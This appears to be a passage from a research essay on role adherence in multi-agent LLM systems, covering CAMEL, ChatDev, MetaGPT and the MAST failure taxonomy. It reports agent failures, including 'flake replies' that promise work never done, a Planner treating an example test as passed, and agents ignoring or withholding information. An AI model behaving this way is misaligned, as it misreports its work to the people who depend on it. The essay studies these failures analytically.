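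Part of that earlier lead came from a low baseline. When Hong and colleagues ran GPT-4 alone and extracted the code from its replies, it scored 81.2%. They also credit 4.2 points of MetaGPT's score to running tests and repairing the code. Without this step, MetaGPT would have scored about 81.7%, almost the same as GPT-4 alone. The comparison is rough because the versions of GPT-4 may have differed, but it suggests that the roles added little on short programming problems.

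Gao and colleagues also studied Self-Collaboration, a team with an analyst, a coder and a tester. They couldn't reproduce its published gains, so they rewrote the prompts and dropped the tester, which had not meaningfully improved accuracy. In some failures, the other agents listed so many unlikely cases that the coder lost track of the main task. On HumanEval, the multi-agent system processed about five times as much input text as a single agent and produced three and a half times as much output.

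Teams still did better on some hard problems. In a mathematics competition, three agents that debated their answers scored 38.3%, compared with 25.0% for one agent. The three agents all had the same job, so the gain came from extra attempts and discussion, not from assigning them different professions.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a newer study of business software, supports the same conclusion. It compares a single agent with a planner and executor that use the same model and tools. The planner sometimes found useful information by exploring the system first, but this helped less as the models improved.

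Roles are hard to test fairly because a team usually has more text to work with, as well as more job titles. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, held the model, tools and shared parts of the prompts constant across five ways of organizing agents. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to forecast the answers to 100 questions from a prediction market. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no two arrangements differed significantly, though 100 questions may be too few to detect a modest difference. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) proposes similar controls for comparing a single agent with a team. It compares whole workflows, including role prompts and the number of calls, so it can't isolate the effect of a role either.

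There is also a question about what counts as a single agent. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) considers a team whose agents all use the same model b. When agent i speaks at step t, the model receives that agent's role prompt pᵢ and the history hₜ₋₁, and draws a message from the distribution

b(· | pᵢ, hₜ₋₁)

Suppose one agent does all the work and switches to prompt pᵢ whenever it is agent i's turn. If it receives the same history and uses the same settings as the separate agents, it draws from the same distribution at every step, so the full transcripts also have the same distribution. Under these conditions, a single agent that switches between the programmer's and reviewer's prompts is mathematically equivalent to ChatDev's separate programmer and reviewer.

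When a single agent matches a team, this shows that the benefits don't depend on having separate agents. Roles may still be useful, because the single agent may go through similar roles in one conversation.

### Different behaviour while the prompt is present

The evidence that roles change behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they improve the software. Salomon and colleagues repeated their runs, making it possible to distinguish differences in how the agents function from random variation. Ron's biography shortened Claude's answers by more than one standard deviation, and Linnea's stopped it from writing code in a fifth of its answers. In ChatDev, the programmer's role affected the kind of program the customer received.

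The differences also depend on the role's text. *As X, Do Y* (2026) describes a test with eight personas and three tasks. Signs of the persona appeared in 16 of 24 outputs when the prompt included the persona text, and in only one when it did not. Roles can therefore make copies function differently while the prompt is present.

These experiments compared runs that had a role from the start with runs that never had one, so they can't replace the removal test in showing whether the divergence lasts.

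## How do agents slip out of their roles in conversation?

How agents leave their roles is easy to see in CAMEL, because only two agents work on the task and all they do is talk. A person supplies two job titles and an idea, such as a trading bot for the stock market. A separate agent makes the idea more specific, in this case by deciding that the bot should trade on what people write about a stock on social media. The agent playing the stock trader, called the AI user, then instructs the agent playing the Python programmer, called the AI assistant.

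Li and colleagues generated 25,000 conversations this way, with 50 jobs for the AI user, 50 for the AI assistant and ten tasks for each pair. They describe four main failures. One is role flipping, in which the assistant takes charge. In other conversations, the assistant only repeats the instruction it received. It may also give what they call a "flake reply", writing "I will..." and then not doing the work. Finally, the agents can get stuck in an endless loop of thanking each other or saying goodbye. Li and colleagues report that some agents seemed aware of the loop but couldn't break out of it.

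Agents swap roles only in role flipping, but an assistant that repeats its instructions or makes empty promises also violates its role, because it isn't doing the work its role prompt assigns.

### Inception prompting, line by line

Li and colleagues tried to prevent these failures with a method they call inception prompting. They wrote prompts for the agents before the conversation started. After that, each agent's message serves as the prompt for the other, and no human steps in.

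Each prompt uses the partner's point of view. With the jobs filled in, the programmer's begins "Never forget you are a Python Programmer and I am a Stock Trader." The trader's prompt is nearly a mirror image. Most of the other lines also come in pairs:

| AI assistant's prompt | AI user's prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" | "Never flip roles! You will always instruct me." | Keep the same agent in charge |
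| The task, then "Never forget our task!" | The same | Keep both agents on the task |
| Write a specific solution to the instruction | Give one instruction at a time | Move forward in small steps |
| Start with "Solution:" and include examples | Write "Instruction:" and then "Input:" | Keep a consistent format and avoid vague replies |
| Decline an instruction honestly if unable to follow it, and explain why | Expect the partner to do this | Avoid harmful or false answers |
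| End with "Next request." | Keep giving instructions until the task is done | Keep the conversation going |
| Continue until the user declares the task complete | Reply with only an end marker when it is complete | Avoid endless thanks and goodbyes |

The AI user's prompt also forbids it to ask questions.

An agent can disobey any of these lines, but the fixed labels make some violations easy for a program to detect. CAMEL ends a conversation if the assistant gives the user an instruction, which Li and colleagues treat as a sign of role reversal. It also ends a conversation after 40 messages, or when the user gives no instruction for three rounds, the user sends the end marker, or either agent reaches the model's token limit.

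Ending the conversation when agents flipped roles suited Li and colleagues, who were collecting orderly dialogues to train other models on and could do without some. But it doesn't restore the roles, and a software company that stopped whenever a programmer gave an order would often leave its customer without a program.

CAMEL's conversations were useful despite these failures. For 100 tasks, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize each conversation as a single solution. People preferred this solution to a direct answer from gpt-3.5-turbo 76.3% of the time, and preferred the direct answer 10.4% of the time. However, GPT-4 is the stronger model and may have improved the solutions while summarizing them.

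### How often CAMEL's agents flipped

In *Under the Surface* (January 2024), Das, de Langis and colleagues used CAMEL's labels to count role flips in its published conversations. They counted a flip when the AI user wrote "Solution:" or the AI assistant wrote "Instruction:", unless the message had both labels. They called a message with neither label an "interruption". Interruptions were often apologies or empty praise.

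Flips occurred in 2.94% of conversations and interruptions in 26.12%. Among the conversations with an interruption, 8.22% also had a flip, which implies a rate of about 1.1% among the rest. In conversations with both, the interruption came first 88.8% of the time. Das and colleagues suggest that confusion may trigger the flip.

The search found flips only by the AI user, although Li and colleagues had seen assistants take charge. The stopping rule probably explains part of this difference, because it ended a conversation once the assistant gave an instruction. The search would also have missed an assistant that gave orders without writing "Instruction:". For both reasons, 2.94% is probably an underestimate of how often CAMEL's agents left their roles.

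The rate also varied with the AI user's job. Das and colleagues found a tenfold difference between some occupations, such as web developer and accountant, with 500 conversations for each. An average job would have had only about 15 flips, so some of the variation must be due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a tenfold gap. Conversation length didn't explain the gap either. Das and colleagues suspect the model handles some occupations less well than others, but each pair of jobs had its own tasks, which may have mattered more than the job titles.

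### The accountant and the actor

In one role flip that Das and colleagues published, the AI user was an accountant and the AI assistant was an actor who was supposed to help prepare financial reports. Some pairs were odd because Li and colleagues had the model list the jobs and then combined them all.

The accountant asked the actor for three months of bank statements, then for credit card statements, and then to enter the expenses into the accounting software. Each time, the actor gave a correctly labeled reply that promised to do the work, such as "I will retrieve the bank statements for the past three months", but didn't do it.

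In the seventh message, the accountant apologized, wrote that there had been an error, and asked the actor to repeat the last instruction. This interruption broke the rule against asking questions. The actor quoted the instruction to enter the expenses. The accountant then wrote "Solution:", promised to enter the expenses itself, and asked for any further transactions. The actor replied, "Next request, please."

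The actor's reply, the eighth message of the conversation, probably caused the flip. It quoted the accountant's own instruction back to it, so the last thing in the accountant's context was an order from its partner, and the accountant carried it out as an assistant would.

The swap was incomplete because the actor never took charge, and its last message was only its usual closing line. Both agents were now acting as the assistant, offering to enter the same expenses.

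In a second, even briefer example, a zoologist proposed three guest speakers for an event, and a social media manager sent the whole proposal back word for word, including the label "Solution:". The zoologist moved on to the next part of the task without waiting for an instruction, and the manager went back to giving instructions in its next message. The search for labels counts this as a flip, but it looks more like a momentary lapse than a change of role.

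CAMEL's data can't show how long a role flip would last if the conversation were allowed to continue. An AI user that stays in the assistant's position stops giving instructions, and the program ends the conversation after three rounds without one.

### Do roles fade as a conversation gets longer?

Das and colleagues found that flips rarely happened in the first six messages. Conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole dataset. They conclude that the model has trouble following its original instructions over a long conversation.

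The difference in average length is weak evidence for this, because a longer conversation has more messages in which a flip can occur. Suppose that every message has the same small probability h of being a flip, however late it comes. A conversation of n messages then has a flip with a probability of about hn, so long conversations are overrepresented among those with flips. If all conversations have a mean length μ and a standard deviation σ, the mean length of those with a flip is

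μ + σ²/μ

With μ = 14.4, this equals 20.1 when σ is about 9, and conversations that can run to 40 messages could easily vary that much. The gap could therefore appear even if the role prompt had the same influence throughout.

A flip can also make a conversation longer, since messages like the accountant's apology use up turns without advancing the task. The stopping rule may have kept short conversations out of the flipped group. If an assistant took charge in its second message, the conversation ended and Das and colleagues didn't count it as a flip.

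The risk of a flip does seem to rise after the start of a conversation. The better evidence for this is that few flips occur in the first six messages. If the risk were constant, most flips would come early, because every conversation has early messages and only some reach a twentieth. But the risk could rise without the role prompt losing influence, because the AI user can't copy a solution until the assistant has written one, and there is less to be confused about at the beginning.

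### Deliberate role reversal in ChatDev

Qian and colleagues use inception prompting in ChatDev, but they also deliberately reverse the agents' roles during code completion, review and testing. This reversal goes against CAMEL's advice that an assistant should not ask questions.

"ChatDev: Communicative Agents for Software Development" describes a deliberate role reversal called communicative dehallucination, in which the programmer questions the instructor before answering. It is meant to reduce coding hallucinations, meaning code that is incomplete, doesn't run or doesn't meet the request. The paper suggests that vague instructions often cause them. If an instructor only points out that something is missing, the programmer may guess what it is. Instead, it can ask for the exact name of the missing library and the class it needs from it.

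If I is the instructor, A the assistant, → a request and ⇝ a response, the two patterns are:

ordinary exchange: I → A, A ⇝ I

exchange with role reversal: I → A, (A → I, I ⇝ A), A ⇝ I

The part in parentheses can repeat. The assistant leads only within this part, and the exchange ends when it responds to the original instruction. The accountant's conversation had no such structure. The accountant's question produced a copy of its own instruction, and nothing returned the actor to its work.

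When Qian and colleagues removed the technique, ChatDev's quality score fell about 22%, from 0.3953 to 0.3094. The share of programs without placeholders fell from 56% to 47%, which accounts for most of the decline, and the share that ran fell from 88% to 84%. The questions also add rounds of conversation, so some of their benefit may come from giving the model more attempts. Still, the result suggests that builders don't need to ban questions altogether to keep agents in their roles.

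### Why agents slip into the assistant's position

Chat models are trained to be helpful assistants, which conflicts with playing the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested this by prompting several models to play a person who had asked an assistant a multiple-choice question. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the person for the answer. A model that stayed in the user's role would not answer its own question.

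When playing the user, GPT-4o kept to its role in only 38.85% of 2,000 conversations, while the smaller GPT-4o mini did so in 80.20%. Llama 3 8B, after its usual training as an assistant, kept to the role in 63.25%. Naous and colleagues instead trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on messages from real users, and it kept to the role in 93.95%. Both versions started from the same base model, so this is good evidence that the later training affects how well a model can play a user.

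The test was designed to draw the model out of its role, so it can't measure how often flips happen in ordinary conversation. A real person who knew the answer might also have given it. But the test was much like the accountant's situation, since in both cases the partner's last message gave the model something to help with.

This training could also explain why Das and colleagues found flips only in agents playing the user, since the model learned to act as the assistant. In a software company, the agents that give instructions would be most at risk, such as ChatDev's technology officer when it briefs the programmer. If such an agent wrote the code itself, it would become more like its colleague, so flips of this kind are not a sign of division between departments.

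Imitation is another likely cause, since half of the conversation each CAMEL agent continues comes from its partner. The social media manager copied the zoologist's entire message, and the accountant repeated two of the actor's sentences word for word when promising to enter the expenses. An agent can copy a message without taking on its partner's role, which would explain why the manager could resume giving instructions so easily. Two published examples are too few to show how common copying is, but researchers could find out by comparing each flipped message with the partner's earlier ones.

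The role prompt may also lose influence as the conversation grows around it. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for signs of this in a model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. They selected 720 real conversations and had the model reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. Both reflections concerned the same conversation, so the difference between them should mostly reflect the role. Averaged over all conversations d, it gives a "user role vector":

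v = average of [h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)]

where h stands for the activations at the start of the reflection.

When Jeong and colleagues added this vector to the activations of Qwen 3.5 9B, the model wrote shorter, more casual messages, even though its prompt didn't ask it to act as a user. The vector also pointed modestly away from most of the assistant traits they examined, such as being accommodating or cooperative.

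In simulated conversations, the activations shifted away from the user's role over time. This is more direct evidence of fading than the lengths of CAMEL's conversations, because it tracks the role within each conversation. But it doesn't show that fading leads to flips, since a model can sound less and less like a user without taking over the assistant's job.

### Flipping in newer models

Newer research on this problem mostly concerns simulated users, which developers use to test and train chat assistants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the most common method is still to prompt an assistant model to play the user. Developers also still guard against role flips. A prompt in *EmoLLM* (2026) tells the model that it is "NOT the assistant" and adds "Do not switch roles".

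The strongest models may no longer need this warning in short chats. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) had each model play the user in 8,000 conversations of at most six user messages. They checked for three errors: copying the task description, repeating an earlier message, and switching from user to assistant mid-message. They also recorded how often the simulated user ended the conversation with the required marker.

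| Model playing the user | Free of all three errors | Ended the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 99.6% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.3% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.9% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 98.6% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | 48.5% |

The four models with the highest error-free rates can't have switched roles often, since the errors counted also include copying and repetition. The two small models did much worse, but the combined score doesn't show how many of their errors were role switches. Small models can still switch roles in programming work, as the Gemma 3 designer and programmer did in the experiment by Basu and colleagues.

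The check relied on a small model to judge whether a simulated user had switched roles, and in a trial that model missed some errors. Its instructions described the switch as writing both sides of a conversation within one message, so it might miss a user that started doing the assistant's work, as CAMEL's accountant did. The conversations were also short, with at most eleven messages (six from the user and five from the assistant), while CAMEL's flipped conversations averaged 20.1. The results therefore can't rule out flips in the long runs that a software company needs.

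Agents also keep some of the assistant's habits when they stay in their roles. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended only about a fifth of its conversations, and CAMEL's agents had similar trouble saying goodbye. Real users revealed about 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro revealed 70% to 77%. Although GPT-5.6-Sol almost always passed the check for errors, at least one of three automatic detectors classified its messages as human in only 10.2% of conversations.

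## How often do agents disobey their roles or ignore a colleague?

The fullest count of these failures comes from Cemri and colleagues, who developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 failure types. In their latest figures, role disobedience makes up 1.5% of all recorded failures and ignored peer input 1.9%. Measured by run instead, each problem probably occurred in a few runs out of every hundred with the stronger models in the study. With the weakest model, ChatDev's agents disobeyed their roles in 45 runs out of 100.

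### How the taxonomy came about

Cemri and colleagues started with 151 traces from five systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT wrote small programs, such as chess and Sudoku. The agents in HyperAgent fixed bugs in existing software, those in AppWorld used simulated services such as email and a music player, and those in AG2 solved mathematics problems.

Six people with experience of such systems read the traces using grounded theory, a research method that builds categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. They labelled whatever went wrong, compared new labels with old ones, and stopped when further traces contained no new kinds of failure.

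This took each of them more than 20 hours. At 15,000 lines per trace, the collection had over two million lines. If the six had divided it evenly and finished in close to 20 hours, each would have read about five lines a second, so they probably skimmed much of it. A reader can notice constant repetition at that speed, but could easily miss a single message in which a reviewer oversteps its role.

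The table shows each of the 14 types as a share of all recorded failures, in the second and latest versions of the paper.

| Category | What goes wrong | Second version (%) | Latest version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System design** | Agent disobeys the task's requirements | 10.98 | 11.8 |
| | **Agent disobeys its role** | **0.50** | **1.5** |
| | Agent repeats finished steps | 17.14 | 15.7 |
| | Agent loses the conversation history | 3.33 | 2.8 |
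| | Agent doesn't recognize when to stop | 9.82 | 12.4 |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | Conversation starts over | 2.33 | 2.2 |
| | Agent doesn't ask for clarification | 11.65 | 6.8 |
| | Agent drifts away from the task | 7.15 | 7.4 |
| | Agent withholds information | 1.66 | 0.8 |
| | **Agent ignores another agent's input** | **0.17** | **1.9** |
| | Agent's actions don't match its reasoning | 13.98 | 13.2 |
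| **Task verification** | Work ends too early | 7.82 | 6.2 |
| | Agents check too little or not at all | 6.82 | 8.2 |
| | Agents check incorrectly | 6.66 | 9.1 |

#### Agreement between the annotators

Three annotators tested whether they would apply the labels in the same way. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because most failure types are absent from most traces, so two people who almost always answered "no" would agree most of the time.

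On the first five traces, agreement between the annotators was low, with a kappa of 0.24. They then rewrote, merged, split and dropped failure types until they agreed. On two new sets of five traces, kappa was 0.92 and 0.84. These average 0.88, the figure the paper reports, so that figure seems to rest on ten traces labeled by people who had helped write the definitions. Kappa was 0.79 on traces from Magentic-One and OpenManus, two systems not used to develop the taxonomy.

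#### A model as judge

To label more traces, Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some examples. The model found 77% of the failures the experts had marked (recall), and 83% of the failures it reported were ones the experts had also marked (precision). Its agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.77. Without the examples, recall fell to 62% and precision to 68%.

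The model labelled the published dataset, which has grown to 1,642 traces from seven systems. People labelled a separate set of only 19 traces. The counts therefore come mostly from the model's labels, although people developed the taxonomy by reading traces.

### What the annotators called role disobedience

MAST's published examples of role disobedience (FM-1.2) come from HyperAgent, where a Planner directs three kinds of specialist. The Navigator finds the relevant code, the Editor changes it and the Executor runs it.

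In one run, the team had to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The Navigator found the code for a slider and a button. In its reasoning, it also proposed a fix and wrote sample code, which its role didn't require. It then sent the Planner only the code it had found. Cemri and colleagues labelled this both role disobedience and withheld information.

The two labels conflict because the Navigator sent the Planner just what its role calls for, and including the fix would have taken it further outside that role. The Navigator's extra reasoning would be disobedience under a strict reading of the role, but not under a more lenient one that considers only what it sent to its colleagues.

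Later in the same run, the Executor wrote that its output was "just an example". The Planner thanked it for running the test and treated the test as passed. The Planner's response looks like ignored peer input, but the published example isn't labeled that way.

A second Matplotlib run has the labels role disobedience, repeated steps and a restarted conversation. The Navigator again worked out a solution without telling the Planner, and the team failed to reproduce the bug. The Planner repeated its opening analysis word for word. It eventually told the Editor to draft a reply recommending that the user try a newer version of Matplotlib and a different kind of plot, then decided to wait for a response.

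It is unclear from the explanation which act broke a role. It may have been the Navigator's proposal, or the Editor's new assignment, since an Editor is supposed to change code. If it was the assignment, the Editor obeyed its manager and the Planner was at fault.

In a third run, on a bug in the code-checking program Pylint, another Navigator worked out a fix but sent the Planner only the location of the code and some excerpts. This was labelled a mismatch between reasoning and action, although almost the same behaviour was labelled role disobedience in another example.

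In all three runs, the Navigator responded to a bug by suggesting a repair, as a general programming assistant would. Like a role flip, this makes a specialist more similar to its colleagues.

### What counts as ignoring a colleague

The published example of ignored peer input (FM-2.5) comes from Multi-Agent Peer Review, a system in which agents solve the same problem and comment on each other's answers. This system is not one of the seven in the dataset.

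In the problem, a painter has 12 rooms to paint, needs seven hours for each and has finished five. The remaining seven rooms will take 49 hours. One agent calculated 49 but then subtracted the 35 hours already worked and got 14. It then received a colleague's solution with the correct answer.

The agent confirmed the colleague's figures one by one, but claimed to have found a mistake. It wrote that the correct calculation was "84 - 35 = 49, not 84 - (7 x 5) = 49", although the two are the same. It rated its confidence in this feedback 10 out of 10 and repeated its own answer of 14.

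This agent read the message and replied in detail, so a program that only checked for replies would have counted it as attentive. But its answer didn't use the correct solution it had just confirmed. The agents had the same job, so the failure can't have come from a conflict between departments.

### From shares of failures to shares of runs

The 14 percentages in each column of the table add up to about 100, so a figure of 1.5% means role disobedience accounted for 15 of every 1,000 recorded failures. A run can have several failures or none.

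To turn a share of failures into a share of runs, one needs the average number of failure types per run. The judge marks each type as present or absent, so it counts a type at most once in a run. If s is the type's share of failures and m is the average number of failure types per run, the share of runs with that failure is

r = s × m

The percentages in the first version are consistent with 382 failures in 151 traces, or about 2.5 per trace. In a later comparison, Cemri and colleagues ran AG2 with GPT-4o on three sets of questions and recorded an average of 2.2 to 3.1 failures per run. If these averages are typical, agents disobeyed their roles in about 3 to 5 of every 100 runs and ignored another agent's input in about 4 to 6.

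These rates don't show how often agents misbehaved within a run. An agent that ignored one message out of 50 counts the same as an agent that ignored all 50.

### Qwen and CodeLlama in the same companies

Cemri and colleagues published counts, which need no conversion, for two freely available models: Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with 32 billion weights, and the older CodeLlama-7B, with 7 billion. They collected 400 traces, apparently 100 for each combination of model and company.

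| Model | Company | Runs with role disobedience | Runs with ignored input | Average failure types per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | ChatDev | 4 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | MetaGPT | 1 | 12 | 2.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | ChatDev | 45 | 42 | 8.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | MetaGPT | 12 | 40 | 5.8 |

When ChatDev ran on CodeLlama, role disobedience occurred in 45% of runs but made up only 5.6% of the recorded failures, because the average run had eight different types of failure. A problem's share of all failures can therefore be a misleading measure of how often it occurs.

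The large difference between the two models within each company suggests that a role prompt's effect depends heavily on the model. Qwen nearly always followed a job description that CodeLlama failed to follow in almost half of its ChatDev runs. The models differ in size, age and training, so the comparison can't show which of these matters most.

CodeLlama disobeyed the customer's requirements in 76 ChatDev runs and 94 MetaGPT runs, and it repeated finished steps in nearly all of them. A model that can't follow the customer's request is unlikely to follow its job description either, so the high counts look more like general incompetence than a tendency to take over a colleague's job.

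Still, role disobedience increased much more than failures in general. In both companies, CodeLlama had about 2.7 times as many failures as Qwen, but 11 to 12 times as many runs with role disobedience. Keeping to a role may be especially hard for weak models. But the contrast is partly because some failures were already so common with Qwen that they could hardly increase. For example, Qwen repeated steps in 96 of its 100 ChatDev runs, and CodeLlama did so in 97.

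The headline figures depend on the mix of models. Across these 400 runs, the share is 3.3% for role disobedience and 5.1% for ignored input, more than twice the headline figures of 1.5% and 1.9%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* lists a version of the dataset with 1,242 traces that leaves out the Qwen and CodeLlama runs, so a count from it would cover a different mix of models.

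### How reliable are labels this rare?

The judge's errors matter more for a rare failure than for a common one. Its accuracy was 0.94, so it was wrong in 6% of its decisions. Let p be the share of decisions in which the experts marked a failure. The judge missed 23% of those failures, or 0.23p. Its precision of 0.83 implies false alarms of about 0.15p. Together these make up the 6%:

0.23p + 0.15p ≈ 0.06, so p ≈ 0.16

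False alarms then come to about 2.4% of all decisions, or roughly 3% of the decisions in which the experts had found no failure. If a failure type really occurs in a share r of runs, the judge will report it in about

0.77r + 0.03(1 − r)

of them. Even a failure that never happened would appear in about three runs out of 100. Qwen's 4 and 1 runs with role disobedience are too close to this level to show that it happened at all, and so are its two ChatDev runs with ignored input. The 12 MetaGPT runs with ignored input and all four CodeLlama counts are too high for false alarms at this rate to explain.

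The real false-alarm rate probably varies by failure type. For example, the judge reported withheld information in only two of the 400 runs, so its false-alarm rate for that type can't be 3%. Cemri and colleagues don't give the judge's recall and precision for each type in their main results, so readers can't correct the counts for role disobedience or ignored input.

The test of the judge was also small. Cemri and colleagues mention ten traces in one place, but elsewhere refer to the third round of labelling, which had five traces. The published scores are consistent with a test of as few as 13 failures, in which the judge found ten and raised two false alarms. With so few failures and at least 14 types, role disobedience may have appeared once or not at all.

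#### Labels that overlap

The same visible problem can fit several failure types. If a programmer doesn't act on a bug report, the reviewer may have withheld it, the programmer may have ignored it, or it may have dropped out of the programmer's context. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between individual failure types and warn that an automated judge might confuse types with similar symptoms.

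In ChatDev, 42 CodeLlama runs had ignored input, compared with 2 Qwen runs, and 46 had lost conversation history, compared with 1 for Qwen. An agent can't consider a message that is no longer in its context, so some of the "ignored" messages may have been lost. The published totals don't show how often both labels applied to the same run.

Other researchers have found it hard to agree on the causes of failures. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people with software backgrounds sorted failures into four broad categories derived from MAST. After practising on examples, they reached a kappa of 0.62, well below MAST's 0.88. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the three had to choose one main category for each failure and used a version of kappa for more than two people. But four broad categories should be easier to apply than MAST's 14 narrow ones.

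*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that different models judging the same failed multi-agent runs can also disagree about the cause, even with the same inputs and definitions. Those judges saw only the team's final response and the correct answer, while MAST's judge reads the whole trace, so MAST's labels may be more stable. Labelling MAST's traces with a second model could test this.

#### No cases in the table of successes and failures

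A small table compares successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. Its percentages are consistent with 30 runs of each. No run shows role disobedience or ignored input, so the table can't show whether either problem makes a run more likely to fail.

Zero cases in 60 runs could still mean a true rate as high as about 5%, by the rough rule that the upper limit is 3/n when something doesn't occur in n runs. The zeros are therefore compatible with the estimate of 3 to 5 runs in 100 for role disobedience. They also don't hold for every ChatDev run, since the published dataset includes one with GPT-4o that is marked for ignored input.

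### Why published figures disagree

Role disobedience rose from 0.5% of failures in the paper's second version to 1.5% in the latest, and ignored input rose from 0.17% to 1.9%. The second version's percentages fit a total of 601 failures, which would mean three cases of role disobedience and one of ignored input. Relabelling a single trace would have doubled the figure for ignored input.

In the first version, which had 151 traces, even the rarest of the 14 failure types occurred six times (1.57% of failures). The second version had more than 200 traces but only three cases of role disobedience and one of ignored input. Adding traces can't reduce a count, so Cemri and colleagues must have replaced some traces or changed some labels.

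*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives the second version's shares for the three categories, which are 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%. In the latest version they are 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%. These differences of a few percentage points matter little for a general description of why teams fail, but the choice of version can change the figures for the two rare types by a factor of three or eleven.

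### Counts with newer models

MAST's figures come from models released in early 2025 or before, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for a company like ChatDev running on one of the leading models of 2026. Several newer papers use MAST's labels, but they differ in what they count.

The rates of role disobedience (1.5%) and ignored input (1.9%) in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) are MAST's percentages, not an independent count. The paper describes them as rates in its own runs, in which agents using models such as Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 looked for the causes of faults in computer services. Those agents worked alone, so they had no colleague to ignore.

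Jha and colleagues report their own results for other failures. For example, Gemini 3 Flash checked its work incorrectly in 66% of its failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats single agents more carefully, dropping role disobedience as not applicable and counting ignored input as a failure to carry information from one step to the next.

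In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) counted errors in teams built from copies of GPT-oss-20B. The teams answered questions instead of writing software. An automatic procedure had tuned each team's roles and connections for one subject, such as law, and Jang and Kim then gave the team questions from another. A larger model labelled 100 records of these runs. Six failure types related to roles and communication, including role disobedience and repeated steps, made up 59.1% of the errors.

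That figure covers too many types to compare with MAST's 1.5%, and the test almost forced agents out of their roles. In one case, a "Legal Text Extractor" received a physics problem about engine efficiency and tried to calculate the answer. The problem had no legal text to extract, so an obedient agent would have had nothing to do. In another case, a Validator was supposed to check a colleague's answer but solved the problem again instead.

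So and colleagues also measured role adherence without asking a judge to choose labels. For agent i, their score is

Rᵢ = S₁ × (1 − S₂)

where S₁ is the similarity in meaning between the agent's role prompt and its output, and S₂ is the average similarity between its output and its colleagues' outputs. An agent scores high if it writes about its own job and doesn't write the same thing as everyone else. The second factor is a rough measure of how much the copies differ.

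When the team tuned for law answered science questions, its role-adherence score fell to 22% of its value on legal questions. Yet it got 41.8% of the science questions right, slightly more than the 38.9% for a team tuned for science. Across the six subjects, the correlation between accuracy and role adherence stayed between about -0.11 and 0.11. As in the Fibonacci experiment by Basu and colleagues, success was a poor indicator of whether the agents had kept their roles. But the score also depends on subject matter, since an answer about engines will resemble a legal role prompt less than an answer about a court case, even if both agents behave the same way.

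*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), in which an agent can consult a stronger model, provides the newest evidence on ignored input in software work. Its failure analysis covers SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Ignored input was a particularly noticeable problem in failed runs where the agent didn't decide for itself when to consult the advisor. The analysis can't give a rate for copies of one model, because the advisor and the agent are different models and successful runs are left out.

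Its method would suit a software company, though. For each failed run with an advisor, the analysis records whether relevant advice was available to the agent and whether the agent's later actions reflected it. This distinguishes an agent that ignored advice from one that never received any. Researchers could also count ignored messages as a share of the messages an agent could have used, which they can't do with MAST's single label per run.

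## Do role violations come from the model or from the company's design?

Cemri and colleagues mostly blame the company's design. They expect that better models alone won't remove the failures in their taxonomy, because even an organization of sophisticated people can fail badly if its structure is flawed. On the opposing view, a role prompt is an ordinary instruction, so an agent that leaves its role has failed to follow instructions, and such failures should become rarer as models improve. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites Arquimedes Canedo's related argument that structured specifications lose value as models get stronger.

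Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute to Cemri and colleagues the figure that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination problems, which matches the sum of the first two categories in the taxonomy's second version. The figure is weak evidence that design is the main cause, because Cemri and colleagues chose to focus on failures that better design could reduce. The categories also describe what went wrong in a run, and labeling a trace as role disobedience doesn't test whether a better model would have obeyed. Cemri and colleagues themselves list the model's limitations as a possible cause of role disobedience, along with flawed workflows and vague requests.

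### Repairing ChatDev

A repair experiment is better evidence because it changes the design but keeps the same model. Cemri and colleagues rewrote ChatDev's role prompts to give superiors the last word, so that the product officer would stop ending discussions too early. They then tested the company on 32 requests, such as a BMI calculator and a two-player chess game.

A second repair turned the one-way workflow into a loop. Work ended only when the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or when the loop reached its limit.

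| ChatDev version | Success on 32 requests | Working programs | Success on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 8 | 89.6% |
| New prompts | 34.4% | 11 | 90.3% |
| New workflow | 40.6% | 13 | 91.5% |

The new prompts gained three programs and the new workflow gained five. On HumanEval's 164 short problems, the gains were about one and three.

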